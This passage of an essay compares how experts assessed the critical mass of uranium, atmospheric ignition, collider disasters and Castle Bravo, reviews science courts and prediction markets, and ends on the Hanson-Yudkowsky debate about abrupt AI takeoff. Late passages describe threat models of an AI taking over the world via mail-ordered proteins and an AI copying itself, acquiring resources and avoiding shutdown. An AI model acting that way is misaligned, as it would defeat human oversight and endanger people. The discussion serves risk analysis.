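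But they were also lucky, because their argument didn't guarantee that the true mass would be this small. In 1939 the American physicist Merle Tuve had measured fission in natural uranium, and his result implied a cross-section for uranium-235 of only about 0.4 barns. With that value in the Los Alamos formula and modern values for everything else, the critical mass exceeds 500 kg, which would take nearly fourteen years to produce at 100 grams a day. If Frisch and Peierls had used the best measurement then available, they might have concluded that a bomb was out of reach. They instead used a very optimistic value, which would violate Drexler's rule of using pessimistic ones.

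In Germany, Werner Heisenberg's estimates of the critical mass ranged from ten kilograms to several tons, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). When he heard about Hiroshima, he at first doubted that it was a nuclear bomb, because he couldn't imagine how the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. He accepted the same basic physics as the British, so most of the disagreement about whether a bomb was practical came from different estimates of the critical mass.

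### How MAUD checked the claim

The British government set up a secret committee, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea. James Chadwick, a committee member and the discoverer of the neutron, noticed that 10 barns was far too large. He remembered Tuve's result but suspected that it was too low, because the nucleus itself has a cross-sectional area of about 1.7 barns. He and Frisch therefore began measuring fission with the cyclotron at Liverpool. They had only natural uranium, but they could infer the cross-section of uranium-235 from their measurements.

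In the summer of 1941, the MAUD Committee put the critical mass of uranium-235 at 9 kg as its most likely value and 43 kg as its pessimistic one. The true value for a bare sphere is just above this range, although surrounding the uranium with material that reflects neutrons cuts the required mass by more than half. The committee's members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief" (MAUD Committee, 1941), but they now thought that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would equal 1,800 tons of TNT. They admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, but thought the remaining error in the critical size was most unlikely to overturn the result.

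James Chadwick told two visiting American scientists that, given pure uranium-235, there was a 99 percent chance of an explosive reaction. According to OSTI, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, then asked a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton to examine the critical mass, partly to verify the British result. The committee's report to the National Academy of Sciences (1941), finished in November, gave a very wide range for the critical mass but called the prediction "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be".

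| Date | Source of the estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee | 9 to 43 kg |
| November 1941 | Compton's committee | 2 to 100 kg |
| February 1942 | Breit and Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| Spring 1943 | Oppenheimer at Los Alamos | 60 kg |
| Today | Computer simulation | 46 kg |

The experts agreed about the bomb even though their estimates still varied by a factor of fifty, because every amount in the table was small enough to carry in an aircraft. This comes close to the standard of proof proposed earlier, since an informed opponent in late 1941 would have had to reject either the measured properties of uranium or the arithmetic.

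The committees established less about when anyone would have a bomb. MAUD expected enough material for the first one by the end of 1943, barring major unforeseen difficulties, but the Americans didn't have it until the summer of 1945. MAUD's estimate of £5 million for a separation plant was also far too low. Nor could the committees establish from physics that anyone would pay for the project. Their finding that a bomb was possible helped bring one about by persuading governments to pay for it.

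### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Physicists on the bomb project also considered a much worse abrupt event, a fusion reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so an explosion that heated the air enough might start such a reaction. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Compton later said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk this.

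Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument against a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere in 1946, in Los Alamos report LA-602. Five atomic bombs had already exploded by then, but physicists had made earlier versions of the calculation before the first test. The calculation compares the energy that a region of hot air gains from fusion with the energy it loses as radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

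Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and that all this energy would first heat the nearby nuclei. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, about 1.6, at temperatures a little above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

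The factor of 1.6 was calculated from pessimistic inputs. It would be alarming if they had been best guesses. The energy required was a second barrier. To heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to split every nucleus in more than a million kilograms of uranium. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kg of uranium, of which roughly 1 kg underwent fission.

The three physicists allowed for a remote chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental basis. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that they gave no probability and no results from which anyone could derive one. Yet Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that the calculated risk was slightly below three in a million. When Kent asked the physicist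 Hans Bethe about this through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe called the number "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up. John Clark repeated the figure on the Extropians list in 2001 but couldn't remember where he had heard it.

### What the Moon says about colliders

In 1999 some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine in New York State that smashes gold nuclei together, might destroy the Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined three ways this could happen. The collisions might create a black hole. They might tip empty space into a more stable state that would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Or they might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself.

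For the second danger, Jaffe and colleagues relied on collisions that had already happened. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some of them are heavy nuclei that collide with each other. About 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to those at RHIC have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹. If even one of the natural collisions had tipped space into a new state, we would not be here. The reviewers therefore put the chance of RHIC doing so at no more than about

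(2 × 10¹¹)/10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

This is an outside view with an exceptionally good reference class, because the past events are nearly the same as the one in question and physicists can say how they differ. Yudkowsky's complaint was about loosely similar past events, which he said are not like repeated rolls of one die.

Those differences matter for strangelets. Iron nuclei have collided about 10²⁸ times on the Moon's surface without destroying it. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet would fly off at high speed and might break up before doing harm. A head-on collision between two beams in a collider could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Another group therefore studied cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, which could produce slow strangelets that drift into new stars and make them explode. That argument fails if strangelets last long enough to destroy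 the Earth but decay before they reach a star.

Jaffe and colleagues conceded that sufficiently unlikely assumptions could defeat both arguments, and said that their case rested mainly on theory. A dangerous strangelet would have to be stable, small enough for a collider to make, and negatively charged, all of which they thought unlikely. Kent objected when an early draft of their paper described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error, and they withdrew the claim. Even the other group's main bound, two in a hundred million, would allow an expected 120 deaths in a world of six billion people. That bound is the largest risk that the observations cannot exclude, not an estimate of the actual risk.

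In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a subtler flaw. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. The Earth's survival would therefore look the same to us whether such disasters were impossible or we had been extremely lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom used the time at which the Earth formed to correct for this, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

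### The reaction that Castle Bravo's designers left out

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT. Restricted Data (2013), a blog on the history of nuclear secrecy, gives the designers' maximum prediction as 6 million tons, so the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as the most they had expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

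The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, only 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6. The designers treated the rest, lithium-7, as if it would contribute almost nothing. But *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) explains that high-energy neutrons make tritium from either isotope. A hydrogen bomb contains many such neutrons, so the lithium-7 became fuel too.

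The designers had made a smaller numerical error than Frisch and Peierls, but it did more harm because people were relying on a different conclusion. The designers correctly predicted a huge explosion but were wrong about how far away a fishing boat would be safe. A wide margin would have protected the boat, but they had no reason to choose one wide enough for a reaction they had left out.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

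Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to show that competent physicists can get a high-stakes calculation wrong. The third of them is the Anders Sandberg who had taken part in the assembler dispute. They argue that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they really give its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

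P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and that in this case the risk would be one in a thousand. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong, and making the calculated risk even smaller would barely change the total.

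One chance in a thousand that an argument is flawed is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if they were closely scrutinized. The argument about strangelets and exploding stars had around thirty steps, so even if each had only one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model may omit something, as Castle Bravo's did. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

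The formula has a weak point, because nobody has data for P(*X*|not *A*). If a reader thinks the disaster would still have only a one in a billion chance if the argument failed, the total stays at one in a billion. Jaffe and colleagues could have replied this way, since they noted that assumptions which defeat the argument from the Moon do not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Ord and colleagues answer that a very low value for this term needs its own argument, which the safety reports did not give.

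"Probing the Improbable" favors several independent arguments over one very precise one, and praises a 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva for doing so. The study argued first that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth without doing harm. And if they were both stable and neutral, any kind that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for a disaster to happen.

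The formula matters less when the stated probability is moderate. Suppose a reader in 1941 accepted James Chadwick's 99 percent, but gave his argument a 5 percent chance of being flawed and the bomb an even chance of working in that case. The probability that the bomb would work would still be about 97 percent. The formula matters much more for the assembler's arm, for which the calculation of thermal jitter gave fewer than one misplacement in twenty trillion. If the calculation has a one in a thousand chance of omitting an effect that spoils one placement in a thousand, the average error rate rises to one in a million. A product with a million atoms would probably have no errors, but it would have a small chance of having about a thousand.

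### How does the assembler compare?

In all three cases (the bomb, the atmosphere and the colliders), physicists already knew most of the relevant laws, the answer depended mainly on one quantity, and part of the argument could be checked easily.

The case that an assembler is feasible is well grounded in known laws. *Nanosystems* relies on quantum and statistical mechanics that experimenters had tested for decades, whereas Frisch and Peierls had to guess how uranium-235 would respond to fast neutrons. But the claim that assemblers would suddenly transform the economy also depends on designers, buyers and courts, and no theory predicts with comparable accuracy how quickly they will act.

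It comes less close to having one decisive quantity. The nearest equivalent to the critical mass might be the average number of working copies that a factory makes before it breaks down. If this exceeds one, the factories multiply. Suppose that Drexler's replicator of a billion atoms can attempt ten copies in its lifetime and that a single misplaced atom ruins a copy. With one error per billion placements, about 37 percent of the copies work, so each machine leaves 3.7 successors. With one error per hundred million, it leaves about 0.0005, and the population dies out. The prediction of the bomb held despite a 77-fold error in the estimated critical mass, but here a tenfold error in the estimated rate of misplaced atoms would reverse the answer. Designers could add spare parts and checks so that one mistake would not ruin a copy, but then the answer would also depend on those designs.

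Even with a firm value above one, growth to a million tonnes could take 40 days or 20 years, depending on the doubling time. A government might call 40 days abrupt and have time to adapt over 20 years. Plausible doubling times for assemblers therefore lead to opposite decisions, whereas every serious estimate of the critical mass in 1941 led to the same one.

MAUD could not build a small bomb, but it could cheaply measure fission in a small sample, because a uranium nucleus presents the same target to a neutron in a thin foil as in a bomb. Chemists and physicists can also test an assembler's reactions one at a time with a scanning probe microscope. They would have to test many, because the factory needs every reaction to work, while the bomb needed only fission. An overlooked reaction would also more often harm a factory than help it, although one added energy in the Castle Bravo test. No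 small sample of an economy would respond to assemblers as the whole would. A single town with a molecular factory could still buy its designs, chips and medicines from everyone else, so its experience would reveal little about a world in which every town had one.

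## Which procedures could settle the dispute?

The MAUD scientists could settle much of their question by measuring fission in a small sample. The people who argued about assemblers in 1996 had no such measurement and no rules for arguing without one. Nobody kept a list of the points they agreed on, nobody had to finish one point before starting another, and nobody lost anything by being wrong. Hanson and others had already designed procedures for disputes like this.

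### The science court and the fact forum

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" to help governments that have to act before scientists agree. Journalists renamed it the science court. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), Kantrowitz wanted scientists to judge the facts separately from the moral and political parts of a decision. He also wanted to keep the judges apart from the advocates and to publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination to the proposal.

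A task force that he chaired for the Ford administration worked out the steps in 1976:

1. The court picks a dispute, invites interested groups to propose cases, and chooses an advocate for each side much as an agency chooses contractors.
2. Each advocate writes down the factual statements on which their case depends.
3. The other side accepts or challenges each statement. The accepted ones go onto a list of agreed facts.
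4. The advocates cross-examine each other about the remaining statements in front of judges, who are scientists from neighbouring fields.
5. The judges publish the agreed statements, their findings on the contested ones, and a list of those on which nobody has enough evidence for a finding.

Drexler took up the idea in the *Engines of Creation* chapter "Finding the Facts". He calls the procedure a fact forum and reserves "science court" for one run by a government. Each side first submits its most important factual claims in ranked order. A referee then leads both sides through rounds of argument, cross-examination and negotiation, in which they look for wording both can accept. Finally, a technical panel approved by both sides reports what is known and what is still unknown.

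The ranking stops a debater from spending the time on an opponent's least important remark. If Hanson had ranked his seven conditions, a referee could have kept Artym discussing the one Hanson thought most important.

Jurs reports the objection that anyone competent to understand a technical dispute has probably already taken a side in it. Letting both sides approve the panel helps with this, because the panel's members can have opinions as long as both sides expect them to be fair.

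### What happened when people tried it

About 250 people met in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976 to discuss the task force's plan. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who had independently proposed a similar procedure, served on the task force. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls that the anthropologist Margaret Mead came to Leesburg as the plan's most celebrated critic but ended up endorsing a trial. The leaders of the main American scientific societies endorsed one too. But Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president in January 1977, his administration had other priorities, and the full-scale test was never held.

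One of the smaller ones took place at Syracuse University, where Mazur refereed the first stage of a hearing on whether the fields around high-voltage power lines harm health. In three years of controversy, the scientists on the two sides had appeared at the same official hearings but had never discussed their disagreement with each other. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who warned of a hazard, gave Mazur a list of their factual claims. Their opponents complained that the claims were vague and untestable, but generally found the list much better after Becker and Marino revised it. Mazur stopped there because he had wanted to find out whether the factual issues could be isolated, and by then it was clear that they could.

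Kantrowitz ran similar hearings at two universities. The Berkeley hearing was about whether chemicals leaking at Love Canal, in New York State, had made residents ill. In 1986, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Star Wars* described the Dartmouth hearing as putting a supporter and an opponent of the "Star Wars" missile defence "on trial". Mazur thought these hearings worked well, though they were closer to college seminars than trials.

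The procedure most relevant to assemblers was used to judge machines that nobody had built. In the spring of 1977, the US Department of Energy had to compare eleven unconventional designs for fusion reactors and thought that ordinary peer review would take too long. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* (1978) describes an alternative in which each design had advocates, who had usually helped to develop it, and critics, who looked for its crucial weaknesses. A panel then scored the design on its physics, the chance that engineers could develop the technology, and how desirable the finished reactor would be. James Decker, who led the organisers, complained that some critics didn't take the job seriously, but he also saw critics change their minds about a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence.

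The separate scores distinguished the claim that a machine is possible from the claim that people can build it, but they couldn't replace an experiment. The department later backed one of the eleven designs, the Elmo Bumpy Torus, for a larger test, then abandoned it in the 1980s.

A science court proposed in Minnesota never met. Two utilities wanted to run a 172-mile power line across farmers' fields, and in March 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on the line's health effects. The utilities agreed to limit the court to that question. The farmers wanted it to consider whether anyone needed the line and whether the utilities could take their land for it, and they wanted the governor as judge instead of scientists. Perpich rejected both suggestions. Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone, two academics who interviewed the protesters, found that health had never been their main concern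 and that they objected to losing land without their consent.

In the small trials, Mazur found that opposing experts usually misunderstood each other, and that once they compared their claims point by point, they disagreed about much less than anyone had expected. The remaining disagreements were always ones nobody could resolve yet, usually because the data didn't exist. He concluded that the judges, who had attracted most of the criticism, were unnecessary, and that a referee could instead help the two sides list what they agreed on and what they didn't.

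Kantrowitz also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded. Nanotechnology fits this pattern. Drexler writes that molecular manufacturing was taboo in the United States for a decade, and that the organisers of the government's nanotechnology programme did not invite a single speaker on it. Drexler had a lot to gain from a public hearing, while the organisers already had their budget. Kantrowitz thought the fusion trial took place because the Department of Energy had the power to impose it, which the governor of Minnesota lacked. Sometimes the threat of a hearing is enough to bring about agreement. The editor of an American cancer journal proposed a science court on routine breast X-rays in 1977, and reported that the possibility alone got the medical societies to agree on guidelines.

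### Can anyone separate the facts from the values?

Many critics thought the science court would fail at its first step, choosing which questions are significant. Casper argued that this choice generally depends on political values. Vice President Al Gore's 1993 report on reforming the government dismissed the court largely for this reason. Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, answers that "you can better separate facts and values if you try", and that Gore did not wish to try. The second claim is a guess about Gore's motives, even though the article is about keeping to the facts.

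Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) give a better answer in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*. They say that only blatant policy preferences must be removed from the statements, and that values both sides share can stay. For example, whether the chemicals at Love Canal made people ill doesn't depend on whether someone wants to compensate the residents.

This reply doesn't answer Casper's point, which is about the choice of questions. The Minnesota farmers could accept every fact about electric fields and still think the court was considering the wrong question. Drexler's ranked lists help because each side puts its own questions first. Artym could have started with the speed of a self-copying factory and Hanson with the price of household goods, and a panel could have answered both questions without choosing between them.

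Values also matter when a panel decides how much evidence is enough. If there is a 90 percent chance that a chemical causes cancer, a panel concerned mainly with health might call the link established, while one concerned about closing factories might call it unproven. Regulators face this choice constantly, and *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* (Cranor, 1993) concludes that science courts have limited potential for regulating carcinogens. A panel can avoid much of the problem by reporting the 90 percent figure and letting others decide whether that is enough to call the link established.

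Some later supporters of science courts wanted them to address policy too. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk remarks on Kantrowitz's strict division of facts and values. In her version, ordinary citizens would hear the experts and decide. According to a post on the blog of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, science courts "don't seem to have taken off" and people need policy recommendations too. Excluding policy is a smaller drawback for the assembler dispute, because Artym and Hanson were arguing about what would happen, not what anyone should do.

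### What would a fact forum settle about assemblers?

A fact forum would help most with the claim that the machine is possible. Smalley and Drexler never said how many reliable reactions they expected, and a referee would have asked them for a number. The two men might then have agreed that heat would not stop a stiff arm from reaching a chosen atom, and their list of disputed statements might have begun like this:

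> At least ten of these thirty reactions will add carbon to a diamond surface with fewer than one error in a million attempts.

If Mazur's experience is a guide, the panel would have reported that nobody knew. The expert review of 2006 reached much the same conclusion without formal opponents. But the thirty reactions would have given laboratories something definite to test.

On the other claims, a forum could settle only preliminary questions. Hanson and Clemmensen could have agreed on how much of the economy is production, and on how long forty doublings take at a given rate. But no panel can establish that someone will build an assembler by 2050, or that prices will then collapse. It could only give probabilities, and neither Kantrowitz nor Drexler proposed a method for estimating them.

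### Idea futures

Hanson had been working on such a method since about 1990. He called it idea futures, now usually known as prediction markets.

1. Someone writes a claim with a date and names a judge. The claim might be that by 2040 a laboratory will have demonstrated the complete cycle of reactions that an assembler's tool would need.
2. For every dollar that a trader deposits, a bank issues two coupons. One pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true, and the other pays $1 if it turns out to be false. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one of them will pay.
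3. People buy and sell the coupons.
4. When the date arrives, the judge rules and the bank pays.

If a coupon that pays $1 if the claim is true costs 30 cents, someone who gives the claim a 50 percent chance expects to gain 20 cents on each one. Such buyers push the price up until other people are willing to sell as many coupons as the buyers want. The price is therefore a kind of average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money each trader risks. People who know nothing about the subject have a good reason to stay out, while someone who has spotted an error in everybody else's reasoning can profit without first convincing a journal editor.

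When traders each bet the amount that would make their money grow fastest over many such bets, the price equals the average of their beliefs weighted by their wealth. Suppose two traders have $100 each, and one gives the claim an 80 percent chance while the other gives it 20 percent. The price settles at 50 cents, and each trader spends $60 on 120 coupons and keeps $40. If the claim comes true, the first trader ends with $160 and the second with $40, so the first has four times as much influence on the price of the next claim.

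Markets can also separate claims that people tend to treat as one. Suppose one coupon pays if a household assembler is on sale by 2050, and it costs 10 cents. Another pays the same amount only if that happens and the price of household goods then falls by 90 percent within five years, and it costs 2 cents. Traders are then giving the price drop a 20 percent chance (0.02/0.10) if the assembler is on sale by 2050. Artym would have needed to argue about the price drop even with someone who was certain the assembler would be on sale by then.

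### Why are distant and drastic events hard to bet on?

A coupon that is certain to pay $1 in 24 years is worth only about 31 cents today if savings earn 5 percent a year. The bank can fix this by investing the deposits and paying the winners in shares of the fund. Even then, traders have little reason to correct a small error. If the price implies a 5 percent chance, a trader who is sure the chance is 1 percent can buy the opposite coupon for 95 cents and expect to receive 99. That is an extra 4 percent over 24 years, or less than 0.2 percent a year. Few people would bother, so the price of a coupon on an unlikely and distant event can stay several times too high.

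A drastic event causes the opposite error. Let *v*₁ be the value of a dollar to a trader if the claim comes true, and *v*₀ its value if the claim fails. Ignoring interest, a trader who gives the claim a probability *p* will pay at most

*m* = *pv*₁ / [*pv*₁ + (1 − *p*)*v*₀].

If *p* is 50 percent and money would be worth a tenth as much after the event, *m* is only 9 cents. Artym thought that assemblers would stop trade altogether. If everyone in the market agreed with him, the price could be close to zero, because traders would expect to have no use for their winnings.

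One remedy is for the skeptic to pay the believer first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted that AI would end the world by 2030, gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world still existed in 2030. For Yudkowsky, this is like borrowing at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, with no repayment if he is right. Caplan has to trust him to repay after thirteen years. The bet is also weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought the end of the world was, since someone with no opinion about AI might have accepted the same loan.

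Opponents can also bet on something that will be settled sooner, as Yudkowsky and a rival did with the Mathematical Olympiad. That keeps the payout useful, but they have to agree on how much the earlier result bears on the event they care about.

A prediction market can settle a dated claim that someone will build an assembler, or that prices will then fall quickly, but only once the date arrives. Until then, the market's price is an estimate. The claim that an assembler is physically possible has no date, so traders would have to bet on a particular step, such as the cycle of reactions.

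### Why don't informed people simply agree?

The two traders at 80 and 20 percent could see from each other's bets that they disagreed. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they started with the same probabilities, updated them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for that event. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

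Suppose two chemists both begin at even odds that a certain reaction works, and each runs a private experiment. One gets a result four times as likely if the reaction works, so she moves to 80 percent. The other gets a result four times as likely if it doesn't, so he moves to 20 percent. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence must have been. If the experiments were independent, the combined odds are

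1 × 4 × ¼ = 1,

and both chemists return to 50 percent without ever seeing each other's data.

This works because each chemist's number reflects evidence the other lacked. In the assembler dispute, most of the evidence was already public, in *Nanosystems* and the economic statistics. If an enthusiast's estimate was 80 percent because he had held it before looking at the evidence, hearing it gave a sceptic no new information about assemblers.

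Hanson argues that different starting points are a poor excuse for continuing to disagree. If someone's optimism comes from their genes or upbringing, it is unrelated to the facts in dispute, so they should stop relying on it once they realise this. That is a good reason for both sides to be less confident, but it doesn't give them a particular number to agree on.

The other conditions also failed. Bayes' rule assumes that people can work out everything their evidence implies, but Clemmensen could only partly check *Nanosystems*. The probabilities had to be common knowledge, and Artym never stated one.

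### Looking for questions that would move both sides

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree in advance which results would count for each side. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran one on the danger from AI in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited eleven people who were worried, all specialists in relevant fields, and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments).

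The specialists gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, while the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. These figures equal odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832. A sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't to reach the specialists' figure.

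The participants discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. They wanted cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. Let *C* be the catastrophe and *Q* an event that may happen by then. A consistent forecaster's probability for *C* is the average of her probabilities with and without *Q*, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. She can't expect her own forecast to move in a particular direction, because she should then move it now, but she can expect an opponent's forecast to move. Suppose a sceptic gives *Q* a 20 percent chance, and would put *C* at 10 percent if *Q* happened and 1 percent if it didn't. Her current forecast is 2.8 percent. An opponent who gives *Q* an 80 percent chance expects her forecast to average 8.2 percent after *Q* is resolved. If he also gave *Q* 20 percent, he would expect her forecast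 to stay at 2.8 percent on average. So for him to expect her to come closer to his view, the two must disagree about *Q*, and *Q* must affect her forecast for *C*.

FRI found few questions like this. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that settling one of the top cruxes would close about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20. Neither side had moved much towards the other by the end of the study. The original subtitle referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, which became "limits" in the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

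The 5 percent is an average over the possible answers, and a surprising answer could close more of the gap. It also depends on people correctly predicting how they would react, which is not easy. FRI picked 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so a less divided group might change their views more easily.

The two sides disagreed much less about the distant future. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population and very low well-being, the median estimate was 30 percent among the sceptics and 40 percent among the worried. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would have such effects. Hanson and Clemmensen's dispute was similar, since Hanson didn't much doubt that something like an assembler would eventually be possible.

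### Scoring the two sides

Even if neither side changes its mind, an observer can use their forecasts to decide which to trust. Suppose one side gave an event an 80 percent chance, the other gave it 20 percent, and it happens. Under Bayes' rule, the observer should multiply the odds in favor of the first side by 0.8/0.2, or four. An observer who had trusted both sides equally should now give the first side an 80 percent chance of having the better account. If the event had not happened, the odds would have shifted by the same factor toward the second side.

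Four such events in a row, if they are independent, shift the odds by a factor of 256. But if the two sides had said 25 and 20 percent, each event would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.25, and it would take 21 in a row to exceed a factor of 100. FRI's participants disagreed enormously about 2100, but they rarely disagreed enough about anything before 2030 for the result to be strong evidence for either side.

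They might have found larger differences in forecasts of how fast AI would improve. In 2022 FRI had held a bigger tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists predicted AI's scores on several standard tests. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that the superforecasters had given the actual results only a 9.7 percent chance, and the specialists about 25 percent. Both groups' estimates were far too low, but the results favour the specialists by roughly 2.5 to one. Multiplying by 2.5 again for each test would overstate the specialists' advantage, because someone who underestimates AI progress in general will be wrong on all the tests.

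The result also supports the specialists' view of how fast AI is progressing more than it supports their fear of AI. FRI found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the questions already resolved and the probability they gave to a catastrophe. In 2026 the institute reported that recent test results suggested the median expert on a newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

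Nobody has collected forecasts like these from the two sides of the assembler dispute. A fair question would be whether a laboratory will demonstrate a complete cycle of reactions on diamond by 2035, with fewer than one error in a thousand. If an admirer of *Nanosystems* gave this 80 percent and a critic gave it 20, a success would multiply the odds in the admirer's favour by four. But Hanson and Artym could both give it 80 percent even if Hanson expected the economy to change gradually, so a success would not change the odds between them. Distinguishing their views would require forecasts of how quickly the factories will double or how long new designs will take, and those forecasts may not be testable until the first factory is running.

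## What has the evidence settled about an abrupt AI takeoff?

Nobody can yet measure how fast a molecular factory runs, but people have measured AI systems for years. An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It is abrupt if it is short and no large effects come before it. Some people who debated assemblers later debated takeoff, using many of the same arguments.

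### How the assembler argument became an argument about AI

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reproduces a long series of blog posts from late 2008. In them, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world, which they called "foom".

Yudkowsky brought molecular factories into this debate as the simpler and less worrying case. He expected AI to move faster because an AI that redesigns AI improves the designer, while a factory only copies machines. He also thought that competing AI projects had too little in common to trade improvements, so whichever got ahead would keep its gains. Hanson had treated the forecasts about AI and molecular factories as the same mistake since *Dreams of Autarky* in 1999, where he also rejected the idea that a small group could take over the world through advances in just one field.

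Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It improves a set of tools, uses the improved tools to make better ones, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that computers could improve the work of the people who improve computers. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, then lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback had been too weak, because too little of what the team produced helped it produce more.

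Assemblers were also part of the argument for an abrupt AI takeoff. Yudkowsky suggested that a superhuman AI could order a few custom proteins by mail and use them to start building molecular machinery. Hanson replied that a week-old computer would have to know how to use those proteins to build a small industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

At the end of the debate, Hanson estimated that an AI's capability would have to double about sixty times for it to go from unimportant to dominant. If that took a week, each doubling would take 2.8 hours, the same as the fastest doubling time Drexler proposed for factories. Yudkowsky answered that people might need years to push an AI to the critical point, and that a two-year takeoff would serve his argument just as well. Each doubling would then take about twelve days. Hanson pointed out that if such an AI became visible after one year,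 the world would have another year to destroy it.

Hanson didn't deny that AI would help to improve AI, but he objected that dozens of factors normally speed each other up and the total still grows exponentially. For the feedback loop in AI to cause an abrupt takeoff, he argued, "that loop needs to be real strong". He had given Clemmensen much the same reply in 1996.

### Christiano's test

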